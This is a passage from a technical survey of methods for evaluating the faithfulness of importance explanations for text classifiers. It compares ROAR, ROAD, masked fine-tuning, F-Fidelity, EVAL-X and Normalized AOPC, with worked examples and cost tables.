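The position of the masks can itself be a clue to the label. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) describes this problem in methods that train one model to select words and another to make predictions from them. The first model can learn to keep "The" for positive reviews and "movie" for negative ones, and the second can learn to predict the label from which word was kept. If training penalises each extra word, the best solution is to encode the label in a single word.

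Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, show that the same problem affects evaluations of ordinary importance measures. They use mutual information, written I, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let C be the class, M the mask, meaning the pattern of removed and remaining features, and x′ the altered input. Then:

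I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side is all the information the altered input contains about the class, which limits how accurate a retrained classifier can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining features, which the evaluator wants to measure. The second is the information in the mask alone. The third, which they call the mitigator, is the information the mask would add for someone who had already seen the altered input.

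Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. The positive ones state the verdict only in the first sentence, and the negative ones only in the last. A good importance measure masks the first sentence in positive reviews and the last in negative ones. The position of the masks then identifies the class, so the mask information is 1 bit, and the remaining words add no information about the class.

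If the new classifier can see the mask tokens, the altered text already reveals the mask and the mitigator is zero. The total is 1 bit, so accuracy can stay at 100% although all the evidence is gone. If the evaluator could fill the gaps with neutral sentences indistinguishable from the original ones, the altered text would reveal nothing about the class. The mitigator would be 1 bit, the total would be zero, and accuracy would fall to 50%, which is the correct result when no evidence remains.

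Between these extremes, mutual information determines only a range for the best possible classifier's accuracy. With two equally common classes and half a bit of mutual information, that range is 75% to about 89%.

Rong and colleagues measured the mask information on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images. A network they trained on the masks alone reached almost 80% accuracy for one version of integrated gradients, compared with about 85% for the classifier for full images. Another network could identify almost perfectly which pixels they had replaced with a fixed colour, so the mitigator was close to zero. With that importance measure, a retrained classifier could therefore stay near 80% even if the evaluator had removed every useful pixel.

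### ROAD fills the gaps and skips retraining

Rong and colleagues' solution, RemOve And Debias (ROAD), fills the gaps so that they are hard to detect. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, weighting each of the four direct neighbours by 1/6 and each of the four diagonal ones by 1/12. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves for all their values together. It then adds a little random noise to keep a classifier from detecting the averaging.

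The filled images also look more like ordinary ones, so ROAD runs the original classifier on them without retraining. To test whether this is justified, Rong and colleagues ranked eight importance measures under different procedures and computed the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

| Procedures compared | CIFAR-10, fixed colour | CIFAR-10, ROAD's filling | Food-101, fixed colour | Food-101, ROAD's filling |
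|---|---|---|---|---|
| With and without retraining, top pixels removed | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| With and without retraining, top pixels kept | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.81 |
| Removing and keeping, both with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| Removing and keeping, both without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.32 | −0.03 |

The first two rows are good evidence that retraining adds little once the gaps are filled this way, and their results hold up on Food-101, a larger collection of food photographs. The last row is less favourable because ROAD brought the removing and keeping tests into much better agreement on CIFAR-10, but the agreement disappeared on Food-101. Rong and colleagues note that the curves on Food-101 were often so close that small differences changed the ranking. Even high agreement would not prove that the rankings are right, since two procedures can share the same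 bias.

Evaluating one importance measure took 3,903 seconds with ROAR and 33 seconds with ROAD. The reported 99% reduction comes entirely from skipping retraining. An ordinary deletion test with a fixed colour took 18 seconds, so ROAD's filling nearly doubled the time.

### What carries over to text

The equation applies to text as well as images. Masked words are easier to detect than greyed-out pixels, because a grey pixel can occur in an ordinary photograph but a mask token never occurs in an ordinary review. A retrained classifier can therefore detect exactly which positions are missing. Cutting the words out hides their positions better, but it shortens the text.

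Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* that ROAD's method of filling gaps depends on properties of images and can only be used on them. It averages neighbouring pixels, which tend to be similar, but averaging "is" and "." does not produce a word. The closest equivalent for text is a language model that fills each gap with a likely word. However, in "The movie is … . I really liked it .", the model may well restore the deleted word "great".

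Rong and colleagues encountered a similar problem when they used a generative network to fill gaps in images. The filled gaps were the hardest to detect, but the network sometimes invented features, such as new patterns on a dog's coat. Skipping retraining would save a similar amount of computation for text, but the high correlations that justified skipping it come from images, so the 99% saving is not a reason to skip it for text.

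In a small comparison on text, *Double Trouble* (2021) applied ROAR to SST-2 with 10%, 20% and 30% of the tokens removed, then repeated the test with a BERT-based version. With both versions, leave-one-out did as well as or better than a variant that averages over likely replacement words. The experiment did not measure how much information the masks carried.

Madsen and colleagues checked whether the length of a text could give away its label. With every token masked, performance on seven of their eight datasets was within 3 points of always guessing the most common class, so length is an unlikely source of leakage in those seven. SNLI was the exception, at 67% for the BiLSTM and 71% for RoBERTa, because they masked only one of the two sentences and the other is a good predictor by itself. The test does not rule out leakage through the positions of masked tokens, because full masking masks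 every position in every text.

An evaluator can test whether the pattern of removed words contains information about the label by replacing all the remaining words with a second placeholder and training a classifier on the result. If this classifier does better than one trained on fully masked texts, the pattern does contain such information. Testing one removal level with one seed takes one extra training run.

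### When a blurred explanation scores better

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, raise a different objection, which they also apply to ROAD. It starts from the data-processing inequality, a theorem which states that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. If someone blurs a heatmap without looking at the image or the model again, the blurred version cannot contain more information about the model than the original:

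I(E; A | X) ≥ I(E; Ã | X)

Here X is the input, E is the importance measure applied to the model, A is the scores E produces, and Ã is the blurred scores. If blurring nevertheless improves the ROAR score, then that score must depend on something other than information about the model.

Song and colleagues chose blurring after comparing two ways of removing pixels at random from photographs of birds, neither of which used a model to choose the pixels. With 30% of the pixels removed, retrained classifiers reached 72.7% accuracy when the missing pixels were scattered, but only 43.8% when they formed a single rectangle. A rectangle removes more information because a missing pixel's neighbours are missing too.

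They then blurred the scores of real importance measures on three image datasets. Blurring generally lowered accuracy after retraining, which counts as an improvement under ROAR, and it had the largest effect on the bird photographs. The results for Grad-CAM, whose heatmaps are already coarse, were inconclusive. ROAD scores also improved. Even without added blurring, the smoothness of the heatmaps accounted for 83% to 96% of the variation in accuracy after retraining, in linear fits across importance measures.

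The theoretical argument has a gap. The inequality applies to the full list of scores, but ROAR uses only the mask made from the highest ones. Suppose a measure gives five tokens the scores 5, 0, 0, 4, 4 for one model and 5, 4, 0, 0, 0 for another. The first token ranks highest both times, so masking the top token produces the same mask for both models. If the evaluator first averages each score with its neighbours, the fifth token ranks highest for the first model and the first token for the second. The masks now differ, so blurring the scores has made the mask more informative about the model. Song and colleagues' experiments show that ROAR strongly favours smooth heatmaps, but they do not prove that the better-scoring masks contained less information about the model.

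Other results do show that an explanation with less information can score better. A random ranking contains no information about the classifier, yet it beat integrated gradients in Hooker and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet. A random ranking also beat a faithful one under ROAR in the example of the ten-token reviews with two sentiment words.

Park and colleagues, who share an author with the critique, add that ROAR cannot distinguish between rankings that differ only in the order of redundant features, because accuracy falls only when all of those features are gone. Their alternative gradually shifts each image in the direction of its importance scores and uses a generative model to keep the result realistic. They tested it on images and tables. It would be hard to apply to text, because there is no natural way to remove part of a word's meaning.

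Song and colleagues warn that the bias may look different outside images, and a simple calculation suggests that it would. In "The movie is great . I really liked it .", the two sentiment words are four places apart. Masking a single run of four tokens always leaves at least one of them, so accuracy stays at 100%. Masking four scattered tokens removes both in 13% of cases, which lowers accuracy to 93.3%. With six tokens masked, accuracy is instead lower for a single run (80%) than for scattered tokens (83.3%). Whether a measure benefits from highlighting whole phrases therefore depends on how far apart the redundant words are and how many tokens the evaluator masks. A second random baseline that masks one run of neighbouring tokens would show the size and direction of the effect for a given dataset. In the common job, it would take 45 more training runs.

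## Training a model once to accept missing words

Deletion tests are hard to trust when the model was not trained on texts with gaps, and retraining at every removal level takes a lot of computation and replaces the model being explained. An alternative is to train one model on randomly masked texts and then run ordinary deletion tests on it. Because the masks are random, the positions of the gaps do not reveal the label during training. The same model can be used to test any number of importance measures.

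Hase and colleagues' counterfactual training is an early version of this idea. Three other methods differ in which model reads the shortened texts:

- In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen and colleagues train the classifier itself to accept masked texts before anyone deploys it. The score describes the deployed classifier.
- Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, fine-tune a copy of the deployed classifier on masked texts. The score describes the copy, and it applies to the original only as far as the two behave alike.
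- EVAL-X, a method from *Have We Learned to Explain?*, trains a separate evaluator to predict the correct label from randomly masked inputs. The score describes how well the highlighted words predict that label.

### Half the batch whole, half masked

RoBERTa learned to fill in masked words during pretraining, which gives it some experience with gaps. But pretraining usually masks only 12% or 15% of the tokens, while a deletion test goes up to 100%. Fine-tuning on whole texts can also make the model forget what the mask token means. Madsen and colleagues therefore replace ordinary fine-tuning with masked fine-tuning:

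1. Leave half of the texts in each training batch whole.
2. For each of the other texts, draw a masking rate between 0% and 100%, with every rate equally likely.
3. Mask each token in that text with this probability.
4. Train on the whole batch with the correct labels.
5. After each round of training, measure performance on validation texts, using one whole and one randomly masked copy of each. Keep the version of the model that does best.

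Drawing a new masking rate for every text makes all amounts of masking equally common. In a text of 20 tokens, each number of masked tokens from 0 to 20 has a probability of 1/21, so one masked copy in seven keeps two tokens or fewer. If every token had a 50% chance of being masked, only about one copy in 5,000 would keep so few, and training would include almost no examples at the highest removal levels.

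Madsen and colleagues tested masked fine-tuning on 16 classification datasets, including sentiment, paraphrases, hospital records and questions about a passage. They used RoBERTa in two sizes, with five seeds each. Averaged over the datasets, masked fine-tuning did not lower performance on whole texts. Masking every training text lowered it and often made training unstable, so masked fine-tuning leaves half of each batch whole. Masked fine-tuning was also unstable in up to three of five runs for the larger RoBERTa on bAbI-2 and bAbI-3.

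One check is to mask the whole text. This leaves only its length, so a classifier should do at least as well as one that always guesses the most common class. Classifiers with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than this baseline. After masked fine-tuning, they did about as well as the baseline.

### Testing whether masked texts look familiar

Nobody knows how accurate a classifier should be on a text that is 40% masked, so there is no baseline for comparing its accuracy. Madsen and colleagues instead examine the classifier's internal activations with MaSF (Max-Simes-Fisher), a statistical test from research on image classifiers. The test checks whether a masked test text produces activations unlike those of randomly masked validation texts.

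A model represents each token as a list of numbers at every layer. For each position in that list, MaSF takes the largest value across all the tokens of a text. It then calculates a p-value from how often the validation texts produced a value that extreme. A small p-value means the value was unusual. One text yields a p-value for every position at every layer, and some will be small by chance, so MaSF has to combine them.

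Within each layer, MaSF uses Simes's method, which sorts N p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the i-th by N/i and takes the smallest result. For example, 0.01, 0.20, 0.60 and 0.80 become 0.04, 0.40, 0.80 and 0.80, so the combined p-value is 0.04. If 0.01 were the smallest of 100 p-values spaced evenly up to 1, the combined value would be 1, because one value that small is expected among 100. MaSF then combines the layers' p-values with another standard formula, Fisher's method, and Madsen and colleagues apply Simes's method again to combine the p-values of all the test texts. If the final value is below 0.05, they conclude that the masked texts are out of distribution.

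Madsen and colleagues ran the test separately for each importance measure because the words a measure selects are not a random sample. Masked texts passed consistently only after masked fine-tuning. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, was a partial exception. They suspect that its 7,542 training texts were too few for ordinary fine-tuning to erase the model's ability to handle the mask token.

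Some datasets, including bAbI-2, failed the test at 100% masking even after masked fine-tuning, although the classifier performed as well as it should there. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the test, because very few of the validation texts were completely masked. Their explanation is consistent with how the masking works, since with masking rates drawn evenly, a text of 100 tokens is completely masked in only 1 case out of 101.

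A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. The test assumes the texts are familiar unless there is enough evidence against it, so a pass may only mean that the test missed a difference. It also doesn't measure whether the predictions make sense. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge both points and recommend considering the result together with the classifier's performance.

### Recursive masking without retraining

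Once the classifier can handle missing words, the evaluator can follow the steps of Recursive ROAR without retraining. The same classifier supplies the importance scores and predictions in every round.

Random masking during training deals with redundancy by teaching the classifier to use words it could otherwise ignore. In "The movie is great . I really liked it .", a classifier trained only on whole reviews can ignore "liked", but one trained on masked reviews learns to use it because "great" is often missing. When the evaluator masks "great", the importance of "liked" should rise, and "liked" should be removed in the next round.

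Madsen and colleagues tested nine importance measures derived from five basic methods. For the plain gradient on SST-2, the relative area between curves (RACU) was 40.4%, compared with 26.1% under Recursive ROAR. The table compares the two scores for integrated gradients, using the smaller RoBERTa, on all eight datasets that have both.

| Dataset | Recursive ROAR | Masked fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
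| IMDB (film reviews) | 35.1% | 35.4% |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 56.7% | 62.3% |
| SST-2 | 32.9% | 45.3% |
| Anemia (hospital records) | 12.5% | 52.1% |
| Diabetes (hospital records) | 26.1% | 90.5% |
| bAbI-1 | 48.2% | 93.7% |
| bAbI-2 | 42.0% | 98.3% |
| bAbI-3 | −27.9% | 100.9% |

Madsen and colleagues write that their approach "drastically outperforms" Recursive ROAR on faithfulness, but they also call the comparison imperfect. A higher score for the same importance measure does not make a metric better, and the scores could differ for several reasons:

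- The classifiers are different. Gradients may be more faithful for a model that has learned to cope with missing information, as earlier research on images suggests.
- Label leakage lowers scores under Recursive ROAR. The bAbI stories, where the earlier experiments showed most of the leakage, have some of the largest gaps. Madsen and colleagues also attribute the narrower confidence intervals of the new scores to the lack of leakage.
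- A retrained classifier can specialise in the words that a particular importance measure leaves behind. A classifier trained once on random masks cannot, so its performance may fall further when the same words disappear.
- The settings for integrated gradients also changed, from 50 steps to 20.

The experiments do not separate these causes. Running the same test on a classifier with ordinary fine-tuning would be an obvious control, but Madsen and colleagues decided against it because the masked texts would be out of distribution, making the result invalid. Their claim that masked fine-tuning makes explanations more faithful is therefore plausible but untested.

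### Why a score can exceed 100%

RACU was designed as a percentage of the best possible result, yet some importance measures scored far above 100%. This happened because some measures are signed and others are absolute. A signed measure gives positive scores to words that support a label and negative scores to words that count against it. An absolute measure ignores the sign and ranks words by the size of their influence.

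Suppose a classifier correctly labels the review "Great acting but an awful ending" as positive. "Great" supports that label and "awful" counts against it. An absolute measure ranks both words at the top, and masking both leaves so little evidence that the prediction is essentially a guess. A signed measure ranks "great" first and "awful" last. Masking "great" leaves "awful" in place, so the classifier predicts "negative".

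Over many such reviews, accuracy should fall to about 50% under an absolute measure, but it can fall towards zero under a signed one. RACU is calculated as if accuracy could not fall below its value at 100% masking. In the earlier example with three removal levels, random masking took accuracy from 90% to 70% to 50%, which left an available area of 20. If a signed measure lowers accuracy to 10% at the middle level, the area between the curves is 0.5 × (0 + 60)/2 + 0.5 × (60 + 0)/2 = 30, and RACU is 30/20 = 150%.

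The results on SST-2 show how much the sign matters:

| Importance measure | Absolute | Signed |
|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 23.5% | −12.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 45.3% | 105.6% |
| Leave-one-out | 54.9% | 171.3% |
| Beam search | | 187.3% |

The two leave-one-out scores come from the same calculations and differ only in whether the evaluator keeps the minus signs, so ranking a signed measure against an absolute one by RACU makes no sense. Madsen and colleagues let readers decide whether such comparisons are fair. They also report the area between the curves without dividing it by the available area, although those figures are not comparable between models.

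On SST-2, signed input times gradient did worse than random masking, while the absolute version did better. The method apparently found influential words but often misjudged which label they supported.

Beam search chooses an order of removal by masking each token in turn, keeping the ten most damaging choices, and repeating this until it has ordered the whole text. Its unnormalised area on SST-2 was 56.4 points, almost twice the 30 or so that random masking left available. This implies an average accuracy of roughly 25% across the removal levels, about half of what guessing would achieve.

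That result needs the same caution as Hase and colleagues' random search, because beam search optimises almost the same quantity that the evaluation measures. Leave-one-out has a smaller advantage of this kind, since it also masks tokens. Madsen and colleagues expected both methods to do well because the classifier can now handle the masked texts they rely on. That is reasonable, but their similarity to the test probably helped too. Beam search is only approximate, and on BoolQ it scored 261.4%, below signed leave-one-out's 323.1%.

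### Fine-tuning a copy

An evaluator checking an existing classifier cannot change how its developers trained it. In F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues instead copy the classifier and continue training the copy on texts with a small random share of tokens missing, 10% by default. They then remove at most the same share of tokens during evaluation, so the copy is never tested on texts with more missing words than those it was trained on.

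The evaluator chooses how many top-ranked tokens count as the explanation and removes a random half of them, up to the limit. For an explanation of s tokens in a text of T tokens:

tokens removed = min(0.5 × s, 0.1 × T)

In a text of 20 tokens, the limit is two removed tokens. An explanation of two tokens loses one, an explanation of four loses two, and an explanation of ten also loses two, instead of half its tokens. The evaluator repeats the random removal 50 times and records the average drop in accuracy, where a larger drop is better. A companion score removes tokens outside the explanation under the same limit, and for that score a smaller drop is better.

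Zheng and colleagues prove that the score can also indicate how many tokens an explanation should contain. Suppose the ranking is correct and a text has four equally influential tokens. As the explanation grows from one token to four, the evaluator removes more influential tokens and the score rises. The score may then level off, but it eventually falls as the explanation gets longer, because the random removals increasingly hit words that don't matter. The proof assumes that tokens fall into groups of equal influence, which is more realistic for the pixels of a handwritten digit, on which they tested the idea, than for words.

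The limit keeps texts similar to those the model was trained on, but it makes the test weak when words are redundant. The test can remove only one token from the ten-token review, so every ranking scores zero for the same reason as in the top-token test. In a 20-token text with the same two sentiment words, the test can remove two tokens. If an explanation selects four tokens, including both sentiment words, removing two of the four at random deletes both sentiment words only one time in six.

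To test the method, Zheng and colleagues made six versions of integrated gradients explanations with increasing amounts of noise. A good metric should rank these versions from least to most noisy. The researchers compared F-Fidelity with ordinary deletion at 19 explanation sizes, from 5% to 95% of the text, and computed the average rank correlation with the expected order. The figures here are absolute correlations for removing the top-ranked tokens.

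| Dataset and classifier | Ordinary deletion | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2, LSTM | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| SST-2, small transformer | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| BoolQ, LSTM | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| BoolQ, small transformer | 1.00 | 1.00 |

(An LSTM is closely related to the BiLSTM of the earlier experiments. BERT and RoBERTa are transformers.)

Fine-tuning often helped a lot on images but made little difference on text. Zheng and colleagues conclude that text classifiers tend to be naturally robust to missing words, so simpler metrics are preferable for them. As a quick check, they suggest measuring accuracy with 5% and 10% of the input missing. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images, the original network's accuracy fell from 73.2% to 41.8% with 10% missing, while the fine-tuned copy stayed at 73.0%. On SST-2, the LSTM lost only 2.6 points without fine-tuning.

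This evidence is too narrow to support a general rule about text. The small transformer on SST-2 dropped 7.6 points with 10% of the tokens missing, and fine-tuning reduced the drop to 1.8 points. Both SST-2 classifiers were much less accurate on whole texts than RoBERTa, at 81% to 82% compared with about 94%. Hase and colleagues found large gains from training BERT on missing words, at much higher removal levels. The check is still worth running because it takes only a few thousand forward passes, but it should extend to the highest removal level the evaluator plans to use.

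The copy's predictions can also diverge from the original's. On CIFAR-100, Zheng and colleagues found that copies trained with more missing pixels stayed accurate on incomplete images but agreed less often with the original network's predictions. They chose 10% missing pixels as a compromise. An evaluator can measure this agreement on whole texts with very little computation, and low agreement is a reason not to apply the score to the original.

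### A separate evaluator

*Have We Learned to Explain?* describes EVAL-X, which scores explanations with a new model instead of the original classifier. This evaluator is trained to predict the correct labels from inputs in which each feature has a 50% chance of being hidden. With ideal training, it would learn the true probability of each label given any set of visible features. An explanation's score is how accurately the evaluator predicts the label from the highlighted features alone.

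EVAL-X is meant to catch selections that encode the answer. On handwritten digits, a selector and a predictor trained together reached 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel per image. EVAL-X reached 11.4% from the same pixels, which is close to guessing among ten digits. A selection method trained in a way that prevents this encoding reached 93.8% with its own predictor and 86.7% with EVAL-X.

ROAR would not have caught the code, because its new model can learn it. EVAL-X is trained only on random selections, in which a pixel's position carries no code. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* applied the test to text and counted a 10% drop in accuracy as a warning sign. However, Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) prove in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* that EVAL-X does not reliably rank explanations without such codes above those with them.

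EVAL-X can also expose a missing step in an explanation. For example, a blood test for heart injury may determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is the better guide to a patient's risk. A selection method can show the scan for some patients and the X-ray for others, and never show the blood test, because the choice itself reveals the test result. A predictor trained together with the selector learns to infer the result from that choice, but EVAL-X does not, so its accuracy should drop when the blood test is missing.

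But a good EVAL-X score is weak evidence of how the original classifier works. Suppose "great" and "liked" both identify positive reviews perfectly, and a classifier uses only "great". EVAL-X can predict the label from either word, so an explanation that highlights "liked" gets a perfect score even though the classifier ignored that word. Training EVAL-X on the classifier's predictions instead of the correct labels would not help, because the two are identical. EVAL-X is useful for studying a dataset because it measures whether the highlighted words are evidence for the label, but it does not measure whether an explanation is faithful to the classifier.

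The 50% masking rate is another weakness for short explanations. In a 20-token text, the evaluator would almost never be trained on two or fewer visible tokens, as calculated above. *Have We Learned to Explain?* reports that EVAL-X performed similarly to separate models trained for each set of features. Still, anyone scoring very short explanations of text would do better to draw the masking rate evenly, as in masked fine-tuning.

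### How random masks differ from targeted ones

All three methods share a weakness of counterfactual training. They mask random tokens during training, but the test masks tokens chosen by an importance measure. Randomly masking two tokens in the ten-token review rarely removes both sentiment words, whereas masking the two that a good importance measure ranks highest does. The classifier has therefore seen many reviews with two tokens missing, but very few missing both sentiment words.

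The classifier is also unlikely to have seen the exact mask that the evaluator uses. A text of 20 tokens has 184,756 possible masks that hide exactly half of its tokens, so the classifier has to generalise from other masks. This is why Madsen and colleagues apply MaSF to the masks from each importance measure instead of relying on random masks. Training on the targeted masks would bring back the risk of label leakage.

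Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that masked fine-tuning, like counterfactual training, has to happen before deployment, which is the method's largest practical limit. The method also requires a model that already has a mask token, so generative language models need some adaptation.

### Five training runs instead of a hundred

In the common job, masked fine-tuning takes five training runs, one per seed. Madsen and colleagues found that it needs roughly twice as many rounds of training, so the table assumes six rounds instead of three.

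| For one importance measure | Recursive ROAR | Masked fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 100 | 5, each twice as long |
| Forward passes in training | 3 million | 300,000 |
| Texts scored for importance | 495,000 | 45,000 |
| Forward passes for integrated gradients, 50 steps | 24.75 million | 2.25 million |
| Extra training runs for another measure | 45 | 0 |

(Training and integrated gradients also need as many backward passes as forward passes.)

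The 45,000 texts come from scoring the 1,000 test texts before each of the nine removal levels, for each of the five seeds. The texts are whole before the first removal and already have some tokens masked before the later ones. Recursive ROAR has to score 11 times as many texts because it also has to mask the training texts. Measuring performance, including that of the random baseline, takes another 100,000 forward passes.

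An auditor checking one deployed classifier needs only one seed. If its developers used masked fine-tuning, the audit takes 9,000 importance computations and 20,000 forward passes, with no further training. Five seeds are needed only to draw conclusions about how an importance measure performs on classifiers of this type.

Computing the importance measure can still take longer than everything else. For SST-2 and the smaller RoBERTa, Madsen and colleagues report 79 minutes for fine-tuning with one seed, 9 minutes for MaSF, 4 minutes for integrated gradients, 18 minutes for beam search and 1 minute for the evaluation itself. Beam search's computation grows with the square of the text length, so on bAbI-2, where the texts are longer, it took almost 21 hours, compared with 2 minutes for the gradient. Madsen and colleagues did not run beam search on the four datasets with the longest texts.

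F-Fidelity saves less computation when the evaluator compares only a few measures. In an image test by Zheng and colleagues, F-Fidelity took 4,026 seconds to evaluate two importance measures, and ROAR took 7,378. Fine-tuning the copy accounted for 2,925 seconds of F-Fidelity's time, about as long as retraining once. Each further measure would add about 550 seconds, compared with 3,700 for ROAR. Using 10 random removals per input instead of 50 would reduce the 550 seconds to about 180. The ROAR figure includes only one retraining per measure, so F-Fidelity would save far more time compared with a version of ROAR that uses nine removal levels and five seeds.

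## What the numbers mean and when they can be compared

A comprehensiveness of 0.25 means the classifier's confidence fell by an average of 25 percentage points when the evaluator removed the top-ranked tokens. Whether that is a large drop depends on how far the confidence could have fallen.

One limit on comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores is the classifier's original confidence, c. If a classifier is 55% confident in its prediction, deleting words can lower that confidence by at most 0.55, compared with 0.95 for a classifier that is 95% confident. Deletion can also raise confidence, up to 100%, so *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* gives the range of comprehensiveness as c − 1 to c. Sufficiency has the same range, but its best value is the lowest, c − 1. If further training makes a classifier more confident without changing which words it uses, both scores will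 tend to rise, which is better for comprehensiveness and worse for sufficiency.

The highest score that a ranking can reach is often well below c, because it also depends on how the model uses its tokens.

### Perfect explanations with different scores

*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two small linear models. Each model returns a weighted sum of four features, which have the value 1 if present and 0 if absent. The weights are (0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4) in the first model and (0.0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2) in the second, so both return 1 when all four features are present. The weights are also the correct explanation, since each weight is exactly what its feature contributes when present.

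To calculate comprehensiveness, Edin and colleagues remove the features one at a time, starting with the most important, and average the resulting drops in the model's output. For sufficiency, they start with the least important. Both averages include the last step, when every feature has been removed.

| Model and order of removal | 1 removed | 2 removed | 3 removed | 4 removed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
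| First, most important first | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | **0.75** |
| First, least important first | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | **0.50** |
| Second, most important first | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | **0.90** |
| Second, least important first | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | **0.35** |

The second model gets better scores on both metrics only because it relies mainly on one feature. An evaluator who compared the scores would wrongly conclude that its explanation was more faithful.

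Interactions between features also change the limits. Edin and colleagues compare two more models:

OR model: 0.7 × (x₁ or x₂) + 0.3 × (x₃ or x₄)

AND model: 0.7 × (x₁ and x₂) + 0.3 × (x₃ and x₄)

In the OR model, either feature of a pair is enough, like "great" and "liked" in the film review, so removing only one has no effect. As a result, even the best order reaches a comprehensiveness of only 0.60. In the AND model, removing either feature cancels the effect of the whole pair, and the best order reaches 0.925. For sufficiency, where lower is better, the best score is 0.325 in the OR model and 0.65 in the AND model.

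No ranking of the OR model's features is best on both metrics. The best ranking for comprehensiveness starts with x₁ and x₂, so both are deleted after two steps. The best rankings for sufficiency start with one feature from each pair, because those two features alone produce the full output. Those rankings have a comprehensiveness of at most 0.425.

### Normalized AOPC

Edin and colleagues propose rescaling each score by the limits for the model and text in question:

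Normalized AOPC = (score − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

The upper limit is the highest average fall that any order of removal can produce, and the lower limit is the smallest. The same limits serve both metrics, because sufficiency here is the same calculation with the order reversed. (The equation printed in the paper subtracts the upper limit in the numerator, but its algorithm subtracts the lower limit, as above.)

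For the first linear model, comprehensiveness becomes (0.75 − 0.50) / (0.75 − 0.50) = 1 and sufficiency becomes (0.50 − 0.50) / (0.75 − 0.50) = 0. The second model's scores also become 1 and 0, so the two perfect explanations now look equally good.

Normalising does not put random rankings at zero, however. The table adds the average score of all possible orders for the four models.

| Model | Lower limit | Upper limit | Random order | Random order, normalised |
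|---|---|---|---|---|
| First linear model | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.50 |
| Second linear model | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.625 | 0.50 |
| OR model | 0.325 | 0.60 | 0.417 | 0.33 |
| AND model | 0.65 | 0.925 | 0.833 | 0.67 |

A normalised comprehensiveness score of 0.5 is chance level for the linear models, better than chance for the OR model and worse than chance for the AND model. Comparing models therefore requires a normalised random baseline for each one.

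### What it costs to find the limits

The exact version of Normalized AOPC tries every order of removing tokens. A text of 12 tokens has 479,001,600 orders, which is why Edin and colleagues used this version only on texts of up to 12 words. But many orders produce the same shortened texts. Twelve tokens have only 4,096 subsets, so an evaluator who stores the model's output for each subset needs at most 4,096 forward passes. For a text of 20 tokens, the maximum rises to over a million.

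For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which appeared earlier as an importance measure. At each step, it keeps the B removal orders with the largest total fall so far. The highest final total, divided by the number of tokens, is the upper limit. A second run that keeps the lowest totals gives the lower limit.

Finding each limit takes about B × N² forward passes for a text of N tokens and a beam size of B. For 20 tokens and a beam size of 5, the formula gives 2,000, but the actual count is 970 because fewer tokens remain to be tried at each step. By the formula, finding both limits for the common job's 1,000 test texts takes 4 million forward passes, compared with 21,000 for the raw score with one token removed at a time. This estimate also exceeds the 3 million forward passes in ROAR's training runs, although finding the limits needs no backward passes. The evaluator can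 reuse the limits for every importance measure tested on that model.

Edin and colleagues choose the beam size by starting at 1 and doubling it until the limits stop changing. A size of 5 was enough for four of their five datasets, but AG-News, a collection of news articles, needed 1,000. For a text of the median AG-News length, 37 words, the formula gives about 1.4 million passes per limit. Edin and colleagues suspect that the models combined words in ways that appear only when several are removed together, as in the OR model, but they did not test this.

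If the beam is too narrow, beam search underestimates the upper limit or overestimates the lower limit. For example, one model's normalised comprehensiveness on short Yelp reviews was 0.64 with beam search but 0.61 with the exact limits.

### Which rankings changed

Edin and colleagues tested 12 public models based on BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and GPT-2. On the short Yelp reviews, the upper limit on comprehensiveness averaged about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB reviews and 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 is therefore close to the limit for the first model but less than a third of it for the second.

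Normalising can reverse the order of two models. DecompX, an importance measure that tracks each token's contribution through all the layers of a transformer, had a comprehensiveness score of 0.61 on the Yelp-trained BERT and 0.51 on a BERT trained on IMDB. Normalising with the exact limits changed these scores to 0.69 and 0.84, respectively.

The next table shows how closely the rankings before and after normalising agreed on the longer texts, measured by Kendall's rank correlation (1 means the order stayed the same).

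| Dataset | Comprehensiveness: order of models | Comprehensiveness: order of measures | Sufficiency: order of models | Sufficiency: order of measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

The order of the models usually changed more than the order of the importance measures. Sufficiency on SNLI is an exception, although Edin and colleagues call the pattern consistent across all datasets. The SNLI and AG-News results are less precise because only three models were available for each. With three models, swapping two adjacent models lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.33.

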